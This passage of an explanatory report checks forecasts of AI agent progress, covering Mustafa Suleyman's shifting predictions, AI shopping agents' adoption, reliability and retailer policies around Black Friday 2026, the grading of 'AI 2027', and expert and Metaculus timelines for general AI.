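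A year later, agents running real businesses still hadn't come close to the tenfold gain Suleyman asked for. Luna, the agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, also started with $100,000, and took in about $20,000 in five months. In the CEO-Bench simulator, Claude Fable 5 exceeded a tenfold gain in its best run, turning $1 million into $12.6 million, but this took 500 simulated days and the customers followed formulas.

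### How the date and the wording moved

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Suleyman allowed much more time. Business Insider (2024) quotes him as "pretty sure" that AI would have these abilities within five years, and "certainly before the end of the decade". The AI now had to act as an entrepreneur, inventor and "mini project manager" and make a profit, which is far easier than a tenfold return. But he also expected this ability to be cheap and widely available, which is harder than one success. Fell, in *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs*, gave a looser deadline, within the next decade.

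On the Moonshots podcast in December 2025, Suleyman said that agents would be very good "in the next couple of years". One of the hosts took this to mean that an agent would pass the $1 million test in 2027, and invited him to correct that reading. Suleyman then talked about something else, so the 2027 date is the host's interpretation.

He made his boldest forecast two months later, when he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, including project managers, lawyers and accountants. This time he didn't mention human oversight. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes the deadline as "within the next 12 to 18 months", which means between February and August 2027.

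In June 2026 Suleyman said that people had misread him and that he had predicted the automation of tasks, not the loss of jobs, according to Telecom Live's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies months after warning*. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treats this as a reversal. Suleyman is right that the February quote is about tasks, but he did weaken the forecast. In February he predicted that AI would fully automate most tasks by a fixed date. In June, as IT Magazine's *Microsofts KI-Chef* reports, he spoke of AI gradually taking over more routine work, and said that people could argue about whether this would take a few years, a decade or 20 years.

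His examples of tasks included having a conversation with a colleague, sending an email and making slides. Conversations with colleagues are a large part of a project manager's job.

By October he was citing a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would take over only about 5% of jobs in the next ten years, according to IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026). This fits his own February forecast only if AI can do most of the tasks in a job but still rarely replace the person who does it.

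| Forecast made | What Suleyman expected | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | an AI with minor oversight turns $100,000 into $1 million ("plausible") | 2025 |
| January 2024 | cheap, widely available AI that can create and sell a product at a profit | January 2029, or the end of 2029 at the latest |
| December 2025 | agents become "very, very good" | about the end of 2027 |
| December 2025 | an autonomous agent buys your Christmas presents | December 2026 |
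| February 2026 | AI fully automates most computer-based professional tasks, including a project manager's | February to August 2027 |
| June 2026 | AI automates more and more routine tasks | none |

### Can an agent buy the Christmas presents?

In December 2025 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Suleyman whether she could be buying her Christmas presents through an autonomous agent a year later. He was "pretty certain" that she would be. Microsoft's shopping agent was still experimental. He admitted that it could buy the wrong thing, but said it always asked permission before the next step.

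OpenAI, Meta, Google and a start-up called Instinct have now launched assistants that can search for goods, compare prices and pay. Meta's Muse passed 10 million users about six weeks after its launch in the United States and Canada, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report. About a quarter of users shop with it, and their average order is around $200. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

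But Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands don't let AI assistants complete a purchase. The policies below come from NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox* and Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*.

| Company | Policy on outside shopping agents, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | blocks Muse and Grok's agent, but may reverse the ban on Muse; is suing Perplexity over its shopping agent |
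| United Airlines | bans them from booking flights |
| eBay, Kohl's | restrict or block some of what they do |
| Gap, Coach | let them browse but not buy |
| Sephora | admits selected agents |
| Walmart | admits selected agents and plans to admit Muse |

Amazon's ban has little to do with how well Muse can shop. Amazon's chief executive has suggested that the company could work with outside agents if they agree on commercial terms. Amazon also earns a lot from advertising, and banner ads are less likely to influence an agent than a person. A forecast based only on what agents can do would have missed these commercial interests.

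The agents aren't very reliable either. Visa had 22 models attempt 15 shopping tasks, and 42.8% of the runs failed. In 54% of the failed runs, the model still decided to buy something, so almost a quarter of all runs (0.428 × 0.54) ended with a decision to buy that the agent shouldn't have made. If an agent had the same 57.2% chance of buying each present correctly, and each attempt were independent, it would get five presents right only 6% of the time. The test didn't include real payments, which could add further failures. In one real case, Muse failed to buy windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone, waited 17 hours and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon himself.

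Most people don't want to let AI make purchase decisions yet. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of American adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction. In a survey by the identity company Okta, 31% said they would probably let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 41% said they wouldn't at all. Their caution makes sense while companies disagree about who pays for agents' mistakes. American Express protects some purchases against agent errors, whereas Best Buy's terms hold the customer responsible.

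Agents still do very little of the world's shopping. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* cites an estimate by Bain & Company that they make 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% by value, so an agent's average purchase is about half the usual size. Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence a much larger share of online sales around Black Friday, $75.8 billion of $357 billion, or 21%. But that figure could include purchases people make themselves after asking a chatbot for gift ideas. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) quotes an analyst who says most people use AI this way, to find products and deals before clicking "buy" themselves.

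With about two weeks to go, Suleyman's forecast is only partly right. Americans can have an agent buy presents from some shops this year, but this hasn't become normal. Few people do it, and most of those who try will probably check the basket first. His interviewer may not have the option, because Microsoft's agent wasn't available where she lived in 2025, and Muse launched only in North America.

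Phone calls are following the same course. On 12 November 2026, Meta let all paying American subscribers have Muse phone businesses for them, such as to book a table or sort out a cable bill. Under30CEO (2026) reports that many businesses hang up when they discover the caller is software. Better speech might help an agent stay on the line, but only if businesses are willing to deal with one.

### Grading AI 2027

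Suleyman's forecasts are short remarks in interviews, so people can easily disagree about what he meant. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to check. It describes month by month how AI might become far more capable than people, and gives numbers for many of the steps.

Its authors later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they then revised to "more like 75%". A development that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive in May 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace, or in December 2027 at 75%.

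This is a fairly small error for a scenario that many readers considered wild, and someone who expected little change would have been further off. But the scenario overestimated progress, whereas most expert forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low.

The scenario was more accurate about how people would use agents. It predicted that assistants in mid-2025 would be able to order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, would ask the user to confirm purchases, and would struggle to become widely used. That is a good description of the agent Suleyman was testing at the end of that year. Although the scenario predicted very fast progress in the laboratory, it did not predict that people would trust the early products.

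### What forecasters expect now

The most relevant current forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). The table shows the institute's 2026 results and the forecasts, as of July 2026, on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

| Question | Who answered | Median date |
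|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 8 hours? (year with even odds) | experts | 2030 |
| | superforecasters | 2028 |
| | the public | 2037 |
| If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, when? | experts | 2050 |
| | superforecasters | 2047 |
| When will there be a "weakly general AI"? | about 1,800 Metaculus users | August 2028 |
| When will there be a "first general AI system"? | about 1,900 Metaculus users | October 2032 |

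The first of these questions is close to what METR measures. If the tasks are like METR's, the experts' date of 2030 looks very late. Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80% horizon of about three hours in May 2026, so reaching eight hours would take fewer than one and a half doublings. At one doubling every four to seven months, that would happen between late 2026 and early 2027. The AI Futures Project puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. A date of 2030 implies a doubling time of about three years, far slower than any METR has recorded for software. The experts may have had a broader range of work in mind, which would make 2030 much more reasonable.

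The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The dates for general AI are further apart, partly because the questions differ so much. In the institute's survey, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That includes purchasing and project management, but also law, surgery planning and all other desk work, so AI could become an excellent project manager decades before it meets the definition. The median expert gives only an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which works out at roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

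Metaculus sets lower standards, and they have little to do with office work. Its "weakly general" system has to pass a Turing test, do well on a school maths exam and a language puzzle, and learn an old video game. The stronger version includes assembling a model car. Neither standard requires a system to organise a meeting of several people.

None of these questions is about when an agent will be able to negotiate a contract, get a price over the phone or run a project with a team of people. Suleyman's February 2026 forecast comes closest, since it mentions project managers and has a deadline. But he doesn't define "most" tasks or say who would judge whether an AI had fully automated them, so in August 2027 people will be able to argue about whether he was right, just as they do about his 2023 forecast.

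Sceptics give later dates or none. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He compared a useful agent to an employee or intern, and thought current agents lacked several things an employee needs, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted at the start of 2025 that agents would be endlessly hyped that year and remain unreliable outside narrow uses. Suleyman's remark in December 2025 suggests Marcus was about right. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

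### Who gets it wrong, and in which direction

There is fairly good evidence that experts underestimate AI's future test scores. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Time horizons also grew faster than METR's early trend.

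The main exception is the scores in *AI 2027*, which came out lower than forecast. *AI 2027* already predicted that AI research would speed up dramatically, whereas most people on an expert panel didn't. Cautious forecasters guessed too low and bold ones too high, which suggests that benchmark scores aren't inherently harder to underestimate or overestimate than other things. Expert panels happen to contain more cautious people.

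The same problem affects forecasts of unsupervised work. Most of the early ones here come from Suleyman, who was running AI companies when he made them. If an expert panel had predicted in 2023 what share of purchases agents would make in 2026, its forecast might have been close to 0.4%, or even lower. The two patterns may therefore partly reflect differences between the forecasters rather than between the things they predicted.

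Still, there are good reasons to expect more delay in unsupervised use. Benchmark scores rise as soon as a better model is tested. But for an agent to buy a present on its own, the shop has to allow it, the shopper has to trust it, and somebody has to accept the cost of mistakes. Any of these can hold up the purchase even when the agent is good enough. In the case of Suleyman's Christmas forecast, the products arrived within a year but still lacked most of the permission they needed to buy things on their own.

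The delay will probably be longest for decisions like signing a year-long lunch contract. An office would first want to see a long record of success, which takes time to build no matter how quickly the models improve.
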